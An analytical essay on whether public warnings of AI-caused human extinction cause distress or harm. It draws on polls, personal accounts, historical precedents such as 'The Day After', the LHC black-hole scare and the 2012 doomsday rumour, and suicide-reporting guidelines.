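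Questions about extinction produce different figures depending on the wording. In another survey, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. But only 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). YouGov's broader question may explain part of the gap, but many people are also concerned about things they consider unlikely.

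Jain's poll also suggests that people who believe in the danger often don't treat it as a political priority. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI. About 2% did both. The headline's "don't care" goes too far, since a voter can lose sleep over AI and still think prices matter more at an election. But the result is a reason not to assume that everyone who expects a catastrophe is distressed.

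Fear for jobs is at least as common, and surveys that ask about it separately show that it doesn't simply rise and fall with fear of extinction:

- Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The figure had been 56% in April 2025, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026), and over the same period the share who feared for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%.
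- Job loss was the top-ranked fear among both Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%) in a survey by Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how people see AI. Households with children were somewhat less likely to name it than households without.
- During 2025, YouGov (2025) recorded a rise in the share of Americans concerned that AI would end the human race, while the share who expected it to reduce jobs in their own industry fell.

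If both answers in the last result reflected one general unease about AI, they should have moved in the same direction, but they didn't. A researcher studying whether warnings of extinction cause distress therefore can't rely on a general measure of "AI anxiety".

Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, used that kind of general measure in its *Survey* (2026), which a Seattle television station published two weeks after Coxon's thread. The article says that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. It lists job security, privacy, climate change and existential dread among the sources of this anxiety, and also mentions irritation at unwanted AI features in apps. The figure may be accurate, but the company benefits if readers conclude that they need help, and it doesn't show how many of these people fear extinction.

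YouGov also polled Americans on 18 to 21 September, soon after the thread. In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes concern as growing. Coxon may have contributed to that growth, but the Hugging Face incident happened in the same period, and the national poll has no comparison group of people who missed the news.

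### What frightened people describe

People who write about their own fear online give details that polls miss. One content writer posted on a discussion forum soon after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. She had first worried that a chatbot would take her job. Then she heard Hinton in the media and began to worry that AI would kill her. She looked for a less bleak opinion but found researchers who were even more pessimistic. She then spent every free moment searching for experts' estimates of when powerful AI would arrive and how likely it was to kill everyone. She wrote that it was like getting diagnoses from "about 30 different doctors".

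Her fear made it hard to motivate herself to save money, look after her mental health or find work she liked. She felt paralysed because she had no technical skills or public influence. She couldn't talk to friends and family about it because they thought the subject ridiculous.

She also described herself as prone to existential anxiety and to fixating on particular subjects. The warnings may have triggered this existing tendency, and another subject might have done the same. The warnings could still have harmed her, and any guidance would be meant to protect vulnerable people, including those with this tendency. She did find one survey of researchers fairly reassuring, because its median estimate of the risk was only about 5%.

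In a second account, a 21-year-old describes burning out and becoming "incredibly depressed" over the prospect of catastrophe, then recovering about a year later with the help of meditation, coaching and a lot of deliberate work on mental health after a breakup. The writer still thought disaster was possible and perhaps likely, but reported having more energy and better judgement than before. This resembles the stories of coping in the suicide-prevention trials, except that the threat hadn't gone away. The breakup makes it impossible to tell how much of the depression came from thinking about AI.

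The person the 21-year-old was writing to welcomed the advice but replied that psychological pain, though not necessary, was a reasonable response in moderation, and that feeling deeply at ease might lead people to assume without grounds that everything would turn out well. They also reported being happy most days while grieving more than most people do. Somebody can evidently feel real sorrow about AI and still function, which is one reason to distinguish distress from impairment.

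Thinking about AI can also bring relief. In another forum exchange, a commenter wrote that suicidal thoughts had become less compelling after recent progress in AI. The commenter saw perhaps a 5% to 10% chance of an extremely long and happy future and did not want to miss it. The commenter suggested that spreading this idea might help prevent suicide.

Someone who was more optimistic than pessimistic about AI replied that it probably wouldn't. They argued that speculating about AI was unlikely to help anyone with depression or suicidal thoughts, and that the online communities that enjoy such speculation tend to be bad for people who are struggling. They recommended therapy, medication, exercise and company, and suggested an absorbing hobby or following one's curiosity, since people can stay curious even when they no longer enjoy things.

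The first commenter's relief shows that talk about AI doesn't push everyone towards despair. But promising a wonderful future with AI is a risky prevention strategy. A reason for living that depends on a forecast could weaken when the forecast changes, and a person who joined these communities looking for hope would also encounter the warnings. The trials of recovery stories offer little support for this strategy, since nobody in them promised a wonderful future.

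All of these writers chose to post and wrote well enough for others to answer. Their posts don't cover people who were too ill to write, or who read a warning and forgot it.

### Grading the evidence

Worry about AI is common, but it is much less severe than injury. The table gives the evidence for each of four grades of harm as of December 2026.

| Grade | What would count as evidence | What exists |
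|---|---|---|
| Worry | People say that they fear an AI catastrophe | Large polls, press interviews and therapists' remarks |
| Impairment | The fear interferes with sleep, work, relationships or plans | A few first-person accounts, with no good estimate of how common this is |
| Clinical disorder | A clinician diagnoses a disorder and links its onset or worsening to AI warnings | People who call themselves depressed, and therapists speaking generally; apparently no published case studies |
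| Self-harm or suicide | An investigation finds that AI warnings contributed | Apparently no documented case |

The first grade may not be harm. Even the CDC wants the public to be concerned in an emergency, and if AI is as dangerous as Hubinger thinks, some worry is warranted. Kinder's shock on the pavement and the neighbour's store of food fall mostly in this grade. Impairment is different because a person who stops saving or gives up on finding a better job loses something even if the forecast is correct, and more if it is wrong.

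For the third grade, a researcher would need to assess people with a standard diagnostic interview, ask what they had read and when, and compare them with similar people who had read something else. Self-description is a poor substitute because "depressed" can mean a bad month or a serious illness, and people who are already depressed may seek out bleak forecasts.

There may be no documented cases in the fourth grade of distress because none have occurred. But the records that would reveal one are also poor, since a death certificate doesn't list what somebody had been reading, and relatives may never have known. Journalists who follow safe messaging guidelines also avoid blaming a suicide on one cause, so they would hesitate to publish the kind of story that a search would find. Cases of harm from chatbots don't count, because they don't involve a public warning.

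### Why death counts can't settle the question

Individual cases are hard to find, and checking whether national suicide figures rose after 8 September would probably not work either.

About 49,000 people in the United States die by suicide each year, or about 3,760 every 28 days, the period that studies of celebrity suicides typically cover. That number would vary between periods even if nothing in the country changed. For rare, independent events, the standard deviation (how far the count typically strays from its average) is the square root of the expected count, or about 61 deaths here. The real variation is larger because suicide rates also change with the seasons, longer trends and the news.

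If a widely seen warning raised suicides by 1% for 28 days, about 38 more people would die. That would be terrible, but it is much less than the ordinary variation, a standard deviation of 61 deaths. Researchers usually want a change of around two standard deviations before they rule out chance, which here means about 120 additional deaths, a rise of just over 3%. A lasting 1% rise would have to continue for almost ten months to reach the same threshold, and by then the economy, the season and AI would have changed.

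Looking only at the people most at risk doesn't make the effect easier to detect unless the effect on them is much larger. In an age group with 400 suicides in 28 days, chance produces a standard deviation of 20, or 5%, which is a higher percentage than for the whole country. Surveys can't detect the effect either, because if 50 million Americans saw a warning and 38 died because of it, that would be fewer than one viewer in a million.

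A much larger effect, such as the 13% rise after reports of a celebrity's suicide, would be visible. It would mean about 490 additional deaths in 28 days, eight times the standard deviation. If complete figures for September and October 2026 show no such jump, that will be good evidence against an effect that large, unless something else lowered the number of deaths at the same time. It will be almost no evidence about whether there was an effect of 1%. A jump would also be hard to attribute to the warnings, because nearly everyone could have seen them at once, as with "13 Reasons Why".

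The absence of recorded deaths doesn't prove that frightening forecasts are safe, though critics can't assume that deaths have gone unrecorded either. Less severe harms are much easier to study. A trial that randomly assigned 800 people to read either an AI warning or an unrelated article would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference in anxiety or hopelessness of 0.2 standard deviations, which is close to the size of the benefit that recovery stories had for vulnerable people. Researchers would probably exclude anyone in a current crisis for ethical reasons, so the trial would leave out some of the most vulnerable readers.

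## What happened with earlier warnings of catastrophe

Broadcasters and campaigners have frightened millions of people with talk of catastrophe before, and in some cases researchers measured the reaction. Two of the clearest examples, nuclear war and climate change, were real dangers that no expert could honestly dismiss. Two others were false alarms: the fear in 2008 that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, and the rumour that the world would end in December 2012. Scientists could assure people that those two disasters would not happen, but no one can give the same assurance about AI.

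### "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast "The Day After", a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. About 100 million people watched. Most probably already believed the danger existed. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years.

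Psychiatrists and paediatricians expected the film to distress people, and so did the network. Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, report that three medical associations and ABC itself warned of possible psychiatric effects, and that the Federal Emergency Management Agency took on extra staff. Overpeck describes the other precautions:

- A group of education specialists advised that children under 12 should not watch and that parents should closely monitor those aged 12 to 15. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group opposed to nuclear weapons, wrote advice for families on whether to let children watch and how to talk to them about it.
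- Some psychiatrists said that nobody should watch alone. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, partly to recruit new members.
- ABC and a non-profit organisation produced a viewer guide with exercises for before and after the film. One asked whether Americans worry about too many things that never happen. Another asked viewers whether they had practical skills that would be useful in a crisis.
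- Hotlines prepared to calm distraught callers, and members of Physicians for Social Responsibility cleared their schedules for the following day.
- A live studio discussion followed the film. The host, Ted Koppel, began by assuring viewers that the cities they had just seen destroyed were still there. Former officials, the astronomer Carl Sagan and others then debated nuclear policy, and the last half hour went to questions from the audience.

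ABC was less willing to let campaigners tell viewers what to do. One anti-nuclear group wanted to advertise a telephone number during the broadcast, but the network refused to show the advertisement then or for 48 hours afterwards. The freeze movement had to offer its efficacy information through local events, interviews and leaflets.

The predicted panic did not happen. Some viewers left the room during the attack, and a 10-year-old girl who seemed to be watching alone called a Washington station in distress, but the hotlines received few calls. One operator said people had "a thoughtful reaction, not a panicked one". Overpeck also found that many news stories opened with distraught viewers even when they described just as many calm ones, so anyone relying on the opening paragraphs would have overestimated the distress.

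### What researchers measured

Daniel and colleagues gave mood questionnaires to 37 people just before and after they watched the film at a church, in a medical school classroom or at home. Average anxiety, on a scale from 20 to 80, rose from about 41 to 55, and depression and hostility also rose. One participant dropped out after writing "drained" on the questionnaire.

The researchers asked everyone to repeat the questionnaires three days later, and 19 people did. Their scores had roughly returned to where they started:

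| Average score of the 19 people retested | Before | Just after | 72 hours later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (20 to 80 scale) | 43.8 | 55.5 | 42.2 |
| Anxiety (checklist) | 10.1 | 12.9 | 7.2 |
| Depression (checklist) | 15.9 | 20.1 | 14.8 |
| Hostility (checklist) | 9.3 | 13.2 | 10.5 |

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Nearly half of the participants did not return the last questionnaires, and the most upset may have been among them. Nearly all of the participants had been to college, and about a third were already active in groups concerned with nuclear war. The study also had no comparison group that watched something else. Daniel and colleagues compared their results with older studies and found that a film about accidents in a woodworking shop had raised men's immediate anxiety slightly more than "The Day After" did. They suggest that an accident with a machine may have felt more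 relevant to everyday life, or that people defend themselves psychologically against a danger as large as nuclear war.

The findings on children contradict the assumption behind the age advice. Cantor, Wilson and Hoffner (1986), in *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film*, surveyed parents the night after the broadcast. Children's distress was low overall and increased with age. A plausible reason is that teenagers understand that they would lose their country, their future and everyone they know, while small children see fires and sick people. Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin likewise argued in *The Day After* (1986) that researchers should expect fears of nuclear war to differ with a child's stage of development. Daniel and colleagues found no link between age and distress, but their youngest participant was 15, so their study can't contradict the result for young children.

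Parents can misjudge what a child feels, though, and many had decided beforehand whether their child should watch. They told Cantor and colleagues that the mass media influenced this decision more than schools did, and that schools influenced it more than religious or political organisations. If cautious parents kept sensitive children away, the children who watched were less sensitive than average. Even so, the age pattern gives people who write about AI a reason to doubt that protecting small children is their most urgent task. A 15-year-old who can follow an argument about superintelligence may be at greater risk than a 7-year-old who sees a robot on a book cover.

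Opinion polls suggested that the film changed very little. A George Washington University poll that Overpeck cites found no change in support for a nuclear freeze. Another poll found that more people supported President Reagan's nuclear policies afterwards and that fewer considered a war likely. But researchers who surveyed people before and after the broadcast, and asked about more than policy, found depressive reactions, including substantial changes in how much people thought about nuclear war, how likely they considered it and how much they felt they could do.

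Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film, which the researchers attributed partly to the publicity about it. If they were right, advice not to watch, or to watch with company, could not have protected everyone the film affected, because people also encountered its subject in the news and in conversation. Similarly, an author can add a notice to a widely shared AI warning, but people who learn of the warning from a headline or a worried friend will not see the notice.

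The calm after the broadcast doesn't show that the precautions worked. News coverage of the warnings about the film was so wide that no comparable audience watched without having heard them. Daniel and colleagues think the publicity helped by giving viewers time to prepare and by making clear that the story was fiction. That is plausible, but the publicity may also have frightened people by leading them to expect psychological harm. The lack of hotline calls is similarly ambiguous, because people can be distressed without calling. The precautions left the film's content intact; ABC still showed the destruction of Kansas City, and then helped people talk about it.

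David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that the film would leave many people with "a sense of hopelessness". The suicide-prevention guidelines reflect a similar concern, and Gergen may have been right about some viewers. But the administration also had a political motive, because it was defending a policy of nuclear deterrence. One of its officials had falsely reassured Americans that they could survive a nuclear war in covered ditches if they had enough shovels.

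### The collider that would not destroy the Earth

On 10 September 2008, the European physics laboratory CERN sent the first protons around the Large Hadron Collider. A few people had claimed that the machine's collisions could create a black hole or another object that would consume the planet. That June, CERN had published a safety report restating that the machine posed "no danger", as Physics World's *CERN hopes LHC report will dispel doomsday fears* (2008) describes.

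No collisions were scheduled for the day the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, and its protons had less energy than those in an American collider that was already running. The doomsday story still spread. CERN Courier's *The day the world switched on to particle physics* (2018) reports some 2,500 television broadcasts and 6,000 press articles on the day, with an estimated audience of more than a billion. A former science editor of The Telegraph recalls headlines such as "Will the world end on Wednesday?" and says that the fear of a black hole greatly increased the coverage.

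James Gillies, then CERN's head of communications, spent years trying to correct the story that the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth. The laboratory held public discussions at its open days, explained that natural collisions in space are far more energetic, and eventually invited about 1,000 media workers to watch the collider start. In *Angels & Demons, Tom Hanks and Peter Higgs* (2024), Gillies writes that the myth "steadily grew" despite these efforts. Most people seemed to treat it as a joke, but CERN also faced lawsuits and death threats, and some schools reportedly closed so that children could be with their parents. Discover reported that some people called the laboratory in tears to ask it to stop, and others emailed scientists asking for reassurance.

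A 16-year-old girl in India died by suicide that week. BBC News reported her family's account that television discussions of the experiment had frightened her, and that they had tried to distract her and told her not to worry. A police officer also mentioned the programmes. The BBC headline presented that fear as the reason for her death, although the police were still investigating. The World Health Organization now advises against naming a single cause for a suicide.

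Reports from the time can't establish what part the broadcasts played. Dawn relied on her father's account, which the BBC also reported, so the two articles are not independent evidence on that point. Rediff's *Show restraint in 'Big Bang' coverage, channels told* (2008) used the more careful word "allegedly" but disagreed with the BBC about basic details, including her father's occupation. None of these reports describes her health or what else was happening in her life. Her family and the police may have been right that she was afraid, and fear may have contributed. But a fear that someone expressed before a suicide is not necessarily what caused it, and journalists working within a day or two could not have investigated thoroughly enough to find out.

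The case is still relevant to AI warnings because it shows that a prediction can frighten people who may not hear from the experts able to answer it. CERN had a thorough safety report, but the family's sources were local television and one another. Reports of the case don't say whether the programmes the girl saw included CERN's reassurance, or whether anybody she trusted could have explained it to her. An author who corrects an exaggerated claim on a specialist website can't assume the correction will reach the people the claim frightened.

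The Indian government responded by warning two Hindi-language news channels, Aaj Tak and India TV, for spreading panic. Rediff quotes an official who said the ministry acted on its own initiative, not in response to a complaint, and relied on broadcasting rules including one about programmes that affect children. The ministry also told two industry bodies about the warning. Herman reports in *World Does Not End; Indian TV Warned About Panicking Viewers* that the channels had repeatedly shown dramatic scenes of the world ending. The media critic Poonam Saxena agreed that such coverage could be irresponsible but wanted broadcasters, not the government, to restrain it. India therefore tried the strong form of safe messaging. But the warnings came in the same week as the switch-on, after most of the frightening coverage had aired, so the episode is weak evidence about whether enforcement protects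 anyone.

### The end of the world in December 2012

The 2012 rumour was chiefly that a hidden planet called Nibiru would hit the Earth and that an ancient Maya calendar predicted the end of the world on 21 December. David Morrison, a NASA scientist who answered the public's questions on a website, became its best-known debunker. In *Doomsday 2012, the Planet Nibiru, and Cosmophobia* (2009), he answered ten common questions and coined "cosmophobia" for a fear of the universe that was spreading among young people. He also criticised the publicity for the film "2012", which included a website for an invented scientific institute that claimed to have confirmed the disaster.

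Reports of distress began years before the date. In October 2009 Morrison told the Los Angeles Times that two teenagers had written that they were thinking of ending their lives. Questions about 2012 had risen from one a week to a dozen a day, and some parents said that their children were refusing to eat. *2012 Mayan Apocalypse Rumors Have Dark Side, NASA Warns* (Pappas, 2012) covers a public video discussion in November 2012, where Morrison said that some of the people who wrote to him couldn't eat or sleep and that others said they were suicidal. Smithsonian magazine's *Questions About the Apocalypse?* (2012) gives his estimate that he had received over 5,000 emails about doomsday in four years.

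All the reports of suicidal letters come from Morrison. There is no obvious reason to doubt that he received them, but he is an astronomer, and nobody seems to have assessed the writers or followed up with them. He told the Los Angeles Times that he didn't know whether the writers were a fringe or a larger cross-section of the public. Some may have been in distress for other reasons and used the rumour as a way to write about it. Others may have been joking. The letters show that some young people connected the rumour with thoughts of suicide, but not how many did or whether the rumour caused those thoughts.

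Two other accounts describe fear about 2012. A NASA spokesman told ABC News' *Not Happening* (2012) that people had called the agency and talked about harming their families to spare them what they thought was coming. Larsen (2013) recalls in *Cosmophobia* that from about 2008, children visiting a university planetarium in Connecticut stopped asking what would happen if they fell into a black hole and began asking whether they would die in 2012.

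Many adults felt a milder fear, even though the rumour had no scientific support. Ipsos' *One in Seven (14%) Global Citizens Believe End of the World* reports a 2012 poll of 16,262 adults in 21 countries, 8% of whom said they had felt anxiety or fear because the world was going to end that year. This figure comes from a single question about worry, and the poll left out children, the group that concerned Morrison most.

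Scientists responded with what Larsen calls probably the largest public campaign against pseudoscience in modern history. NASA, planetariums, astronomical societies and volunteers answered the claims in videos, lectures and websites, and one website had over 20,000 visitors on 16 December 2012 alone. But Morrison found it very hard to persuade people who distrusted scientists and the government. His 2009 article offered frightened readers facts rather than help, and its further reading list covers astronomy, the origins of the rumour and the film but includes no crisis line or advice for worried parents. Some of its answers call the claims silly, which might comfort some readers but embarrass those who were already afraid to ask.

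The date passed without the mass suicides that some astronomers had feared. They had in mind the 39 members of the Heaven's Gate group who died in 1997 amid rumours about a comet. Larsen mentions an attack on schoolchildren in China that press reports linked to the 2012 rumour, but those reports are no better proof of cause than the 2008 reports from India. The absence of a mass suicide doesn't rule out individual deaths, which would be hard to detect for the same reasons as deaths connected with AI warnings. It also doesn't show that the campaign worked, since mass suicides might have been just as unlikely without it.

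### Distress about climate change

Climate change has no date after which everyone can stop worrying. *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government responses to climate change* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known survey of young people's feelings about climate change. It covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried, 75% thought the future was frightening, and more than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily life.

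The last figure comes closest to measuring impairment, but it is broad. Daily life included sleeping, eating, concentrating, studying, relationships and having fun, so the same answer could come from someone who can't get out of bed or someone who enjoys holidays less. Participants also judged the cause for themselves. In *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults*, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) asked similar questions of nearly 16,000 Americans of the same age. About 58% were very or extremely worried, and 38% reported an effect on daily life. In both surveys, many people were very worried but did not report that it disrupted their lives.

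Clayton and Karazsia (2020), in *Development and validation of a measure of climate change anxiety*, tried to measure how much this anxiety disrupts people's lives. Their questionnaire covers whether thinking about climate change makes it difficult to sleep or concentrate, and whether it interferes with work, study or time with other people. Powell describes how Diamond and Bachman used surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984 to separate "nuclear concern", or worrying often about the risk of war, from "nuclear despair", or believing that annihilation was coming. A survey about AI could easily include both sets of questions. The answers would show whether someone who worries about AI every week has also lost hope, and whether either feeling keeps them from working or sleeping.

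These surveys measure how people feel about climate change, not how a particular message affected them. Hickman and colleagues found that worry and disruption tended to be greater in poorer countries and in those most directly affected by climate change. Some of that distress presumably came from floods, heat and fires, so gentler reporting would not remove it. Distress was also associated with the belief that governments were responding badly and had betrayed young people. This doesn't prove that better policy would relieve distress, but it does suggest that soothing messages about a real threat are risky, because a young person who already thinks the authorities are failing may take reassurance as further evidence of that failure.

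Surveys about AI would face less of the first problem, because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe the way people have lived through floods. Distress about extinction must come largely from what people have read, heard or worked out for themselves.

### When nobody can say that the danger is false

It was both kind and truthful to tell people who feared the collider or the Maya calendar that the catastrophe wasn't going to happen. They could also wait for the date to pass. Gillies writes that once the collider was running, "with the world clearly still in place", excitement about discoveries replaced the myth. People afraid of AI can't be offered either comfort. Even researchers who consider Evan Hubinger's estimate far too high can't prove that the chance of extinction is zero. The fear also isn't tied to a single date, so people can still fear 2035 if 2030 passes safely.

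Some frightening beliefs about AI are false and can be corrected, such as the belief that scientists have determined the date of extinction or that every expert expects it. Accurate information can bring some relief, as one survey of researchers did for the content writer frightened by Hinton. Correcting these mistakes does not settle the real disagreement about the risk. The correction should probably come from someone the reader already trusts and appear where the reader saw the original claim, since the collider and 2012 campaigns had trouble reaching frightened people in other ways.

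"The Day After" is a closer precedent for the part of the danger that nobody can rule out. Its audience had advance notice, advice on watching with others, a guide to talking about the film and a discussion immediately afterwards, none of which required anyone to claim that nuclear war was impossible. But the film lasted one evening, and the people Daniel and colleagues retested had three days to recover. Somebody who follows AI news may see another warning before the distress from the last has faded. A study of AI warnings would therefore have to expose people to several warnings over weeks and keep measuring their mood, because one questionnaire after one article could miss harm that builds up.

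## Where the comparison with suicide reporting holds and where it fails

The proposal to borrow from suicide prevention depends on an analogy. Journalists can report a suicide in ways that endanger some readers or in ways that mostly don't, and both versions tell the public what happened. If the same is true of AI warnings, their authors have the same reason to be careful. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

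1. Some messages raise the risk of harm for a minority of the people who receive them.
2. Small changes of wording or presentation lower that risk.
3. The changes cost little truth and little reach.
4. Authors should therefore make the changes.

The conclusion also requires the assumption that people should prevent harm to others when they can do so with little sacrifice. Few people would dispute that, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the three premises.

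### Whether warnings put some readers at risk

There is good evidence that coverage of celebrity suicides puts some readers at risk. The World Health Organization adds that the extra deaths are not simply ones that would have happened a little later anyway, because suicides do not fall below their usual level afterwards.

AI warnings cause worry and sometimes impairment, but nobody has documented a death from them. Nobody seems to have checked whether the warnings increase people's overall distress, either. If they mostly give anxious people a new topic for anxiety those people would have felt anyway, the warnings do less harm than frightened people's own accounts suggest.

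The premise is still plausible if "harm" means distress that interferes with daily life, but preventing that distress justifies less than preventing a death, which is worth leaving out a good deal of detail. Sparing someone a few bad weeks is worth adding a sentence or writing a more careful headline, but not hiding a forecast that the author believes.

### Whether wording makes the difference

Journalists covering a suicide can usually report the news without the dangerous details. They can tell readers that an actor has died, and what the actor's life meant to people, without describing the method.

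In an AI warning, the frightening part is usually the news itself. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes an interview that Geoffrey Hinton gave to the BBC's "Newsnight" the day after Jacob Coxon's thread. Hinton called Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Hinton's phrase was already mild, and a gentler tone would not have helped a viewer who was frightened by the number.

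An author can cut some parts of a warning, such as a lurid description of how people would die or a passing remark that nothing matters any more, without losing the forecast or the reasons for it. These cuts may not protect readers as much as leaving out a suicide method does, because a method gives readers practical knowledge that they can use to harm themselves.

### What the changes cost

The public loses almost nothing when a report leaves out a suicide method, but the WHO still treats the decision as a trade-off between the public's "right to know" and the risk of causing harm.

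Whether softening an AI warning makes it less accurate depends on what its author believes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% would be more accurate without the line "we are all going to die," but someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain would have to misstate their view to soften the warning. A conditional warning falls between these cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a prediction about what will happen if somebody builds superintelligence and leaves open whether anybody will, so they can state it at full strength without presenting the end of humanity as settled.

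Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, gives four reasons against toning warnings down. First, people lose trust in a speaker when they notice the speaker dwelling on problems he considers secondary. Second, directness works better in practice. Soares describes a dinner where guests raised the danger of terrorists using AI, and an elected official replied that self-improving AI was a more urgent fear. Third, measures against job losses or deepfakes would not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Fourth, there may be too little time to introduce the subject gradually.

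These are good reasons not to hide extinction behind another topic, but much weaker reasons to reject the habits that suicide-prevention guidelines suggest. An author can say plainly that AI may kill everyone and then explain what governments could do about it.

A forum user called tcelferact made a similar proposal to other people worried about AI, saying that authors should ask themselves what action they want readers to take, and have a good answer, but should not censor realistic appraisals. Two people replied that truth should come first wherever it conflicts with readers' feelings. The proposal already allowed for that, so they may have disagreed more about how often such conflicts arise than about the rule.

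Frightening wording can also reduce a warning's reach. tcelferact found titles such as "We're All Gonna Die" so hard to take that they used the forum less. But Coxon's frightening thread spread very widely, and nobody can know whether a calmer one would have spread as far.

### An event that readers cannot copy

The biggest difference between the two subjects is that a person can imitate a suicide but not an extinction. The WHO compares coverage of a celebrity's suicide to a celebrity endorsement, which can lead people to copy what a famous person does. It also reports that any rise in suicides after such coverage usually peaks within three days and levels off after about two weeks. A famous person who predicts an AI catastrophe may instead convince people that it will happen, and their fear may last for years.

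Readers can still copy smaller actions, and might stop saving or leave university because people they admire have done so. Zvi points out that religious believers who expected Judgment Day often made poor decisions "even given their beliefs". An article that presents such choices as what clear-sighted people do could spread them by imitation. An author who doesn't mean to recommend them can avoid presenting them this way without changing the forecast.

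### Alarm as the point of a warning

A report of a suicide can serve its purpose without alarming anyone, and the WHO prefers that newspapers run it on an inside page, where fewer people will notice it. But a warning about AI catastrophe fails if few people notice it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who ask "If the alarm is not sounded now, then when?", intend their warning to alarm people.

Readers also have more at stake in an AI warning than in a suicide report. They lose nothing by not knowing how a stranger died, but if an AI warning is correct, they are in danger themselves and may want to vote, protest or plan their lives differently.

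A warning need not cause despair. In the discussion of tcelferact's proposal, a commenter named Geoffrey Miller called despair and resignation probably the least useful emotions, since people who feel them tend to wait passively for disaster. He thought anger and moral outrage were more likely to make people act together, but admitted that outrage divides people into camps, can motivate violence and makes it harder to think clearly. If Miller is right, campaigners can remove hopelessness cues with little loss, though making their warnings less prominent would set them back a lot. Anger may also be no safer than fear for a reader who is already unwell.

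### What a truthful reassurance would be

Suicide-prevention messages can offer well-supported hope. The WHO states that acute suicide risk is often short-term, that suicidal people are often ambivalent about dying, and that many people who live through a near-fatal attempt are later glad they survived. These statements draw on the experience of many people who have been through a crisis.

The obvious equivalent for AI would be "this probably won't happen", but people who have studied the question disagree about whether that is true. A review on Lawfare, a law and national security website, lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares's book leaves open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. A writer would have to answer at least some of these questions to offer a confident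 reassurance, too.

Sceptics offer different kinds of reassurance. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) says that people need not worry about extinction by 2030. He argues that even a superintelligent AI that wanted to take over would still need a way to kill everyone, and that nobody has given a convincing account of one. An editor who quoted Marcus to show that AI is safe would be misrepresenting him, because he expects superintelligence to arrive eventually and thinks AI is already doing harm. In *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026), he rejects a statement by Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, that everything is going to be fine, finding it no more credible than the claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that he warned in October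 that AI would cost lives.

Ball thinks the AI industry has cultivated a myth of its own genius and that journalists too readily assume the people making the technology know best. He doesn't want to argue about probabilities. On this view, a truthful reassurance would be that an insider's 10% is an opinion, which readers are free to distrust. That could comfort someone who has mistaken the number for a measurement. But a company can profit from a frightening story that is also true, and Hinton left Google to speak more freely about the danger. A frightened reader who doubts the source of a forecast still doesn't know how large the risk is.

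The blogger Nathan Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim preposterous and complains that experts never fully rule out destruction. Hamiel's example is a report in which the research organisation RAND could not show that AI would definitely threaten extinction in any of its scenarios, but added that "we could not rule out the possibility". Hamiel wants authors to make clear that they mean a minuscule chance. The complaint has some merit, because "can't rule it out" could describe one chance in ten or one in a billion. But Hubinger doesn't think the chance is minuscule, so could not truthfully write that it is.

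The computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote *You will be OK* for young people frightened by online discussion of AI. Barak works on alignment at an AI company and is optimistic about it. Barak also argues that if there is a chance X of a catastrophe that you can't affect, you should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X, as Americans and Russians did when they went about their lives during the Cold War.

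Suppose that saving money means giving up enjoyment worth c now for a benefit b later, which comes only if the world survives. If the probability of catastrophe is X, saving is worthwhile when (1 − X)b is greater than c. The benefit therefore has to be more than 1.25 times c if X is 20%, and more than ten times c if X is 90%. So the advice suits nearly everyone at moderate estimates of the risk but becomes harder to follow as X approaches 1, a limit that Barak acknowledges.

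Readers objected to the title first. One wrote that nobody could honestly and confidently say it, and another suggested "act like you will be OK". Barak explained in an addendum of 1 January 2026 that the title combined a prediction with a working hypothesis for daily life, and was not a guarantee. A reader replied that people sensibly pay attention to risks far below 50%, which is why they wear seat belts. Barak agreed that people should take precautions but thought they should then stop dwelling on the danger.

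A MIRI employee made a different criticism, that the uncertainty itself caused the dread. Experts contradict one another, so ordinary people can't simply trust them. People also had little reason to take comfort from someone whose company was building the technology. Even accurate reassurance may fail if the reader distrusts the person giving it.

People who think the risk is high have their own versions. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they are not trying to overwhelm readers with pessimism. They end the book with a chapter on hope because they believe governments could still prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, shares their concern about the race to build it but is less optimistic that the world can delay it long enough. Zvi argues that a normal life is worth living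 even if doom is very likely and fairly soon. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby, who expects the worst, repeats earlier advice to be gentle with yourself and not to act rashly, but concedes that this is "not really a full answer".

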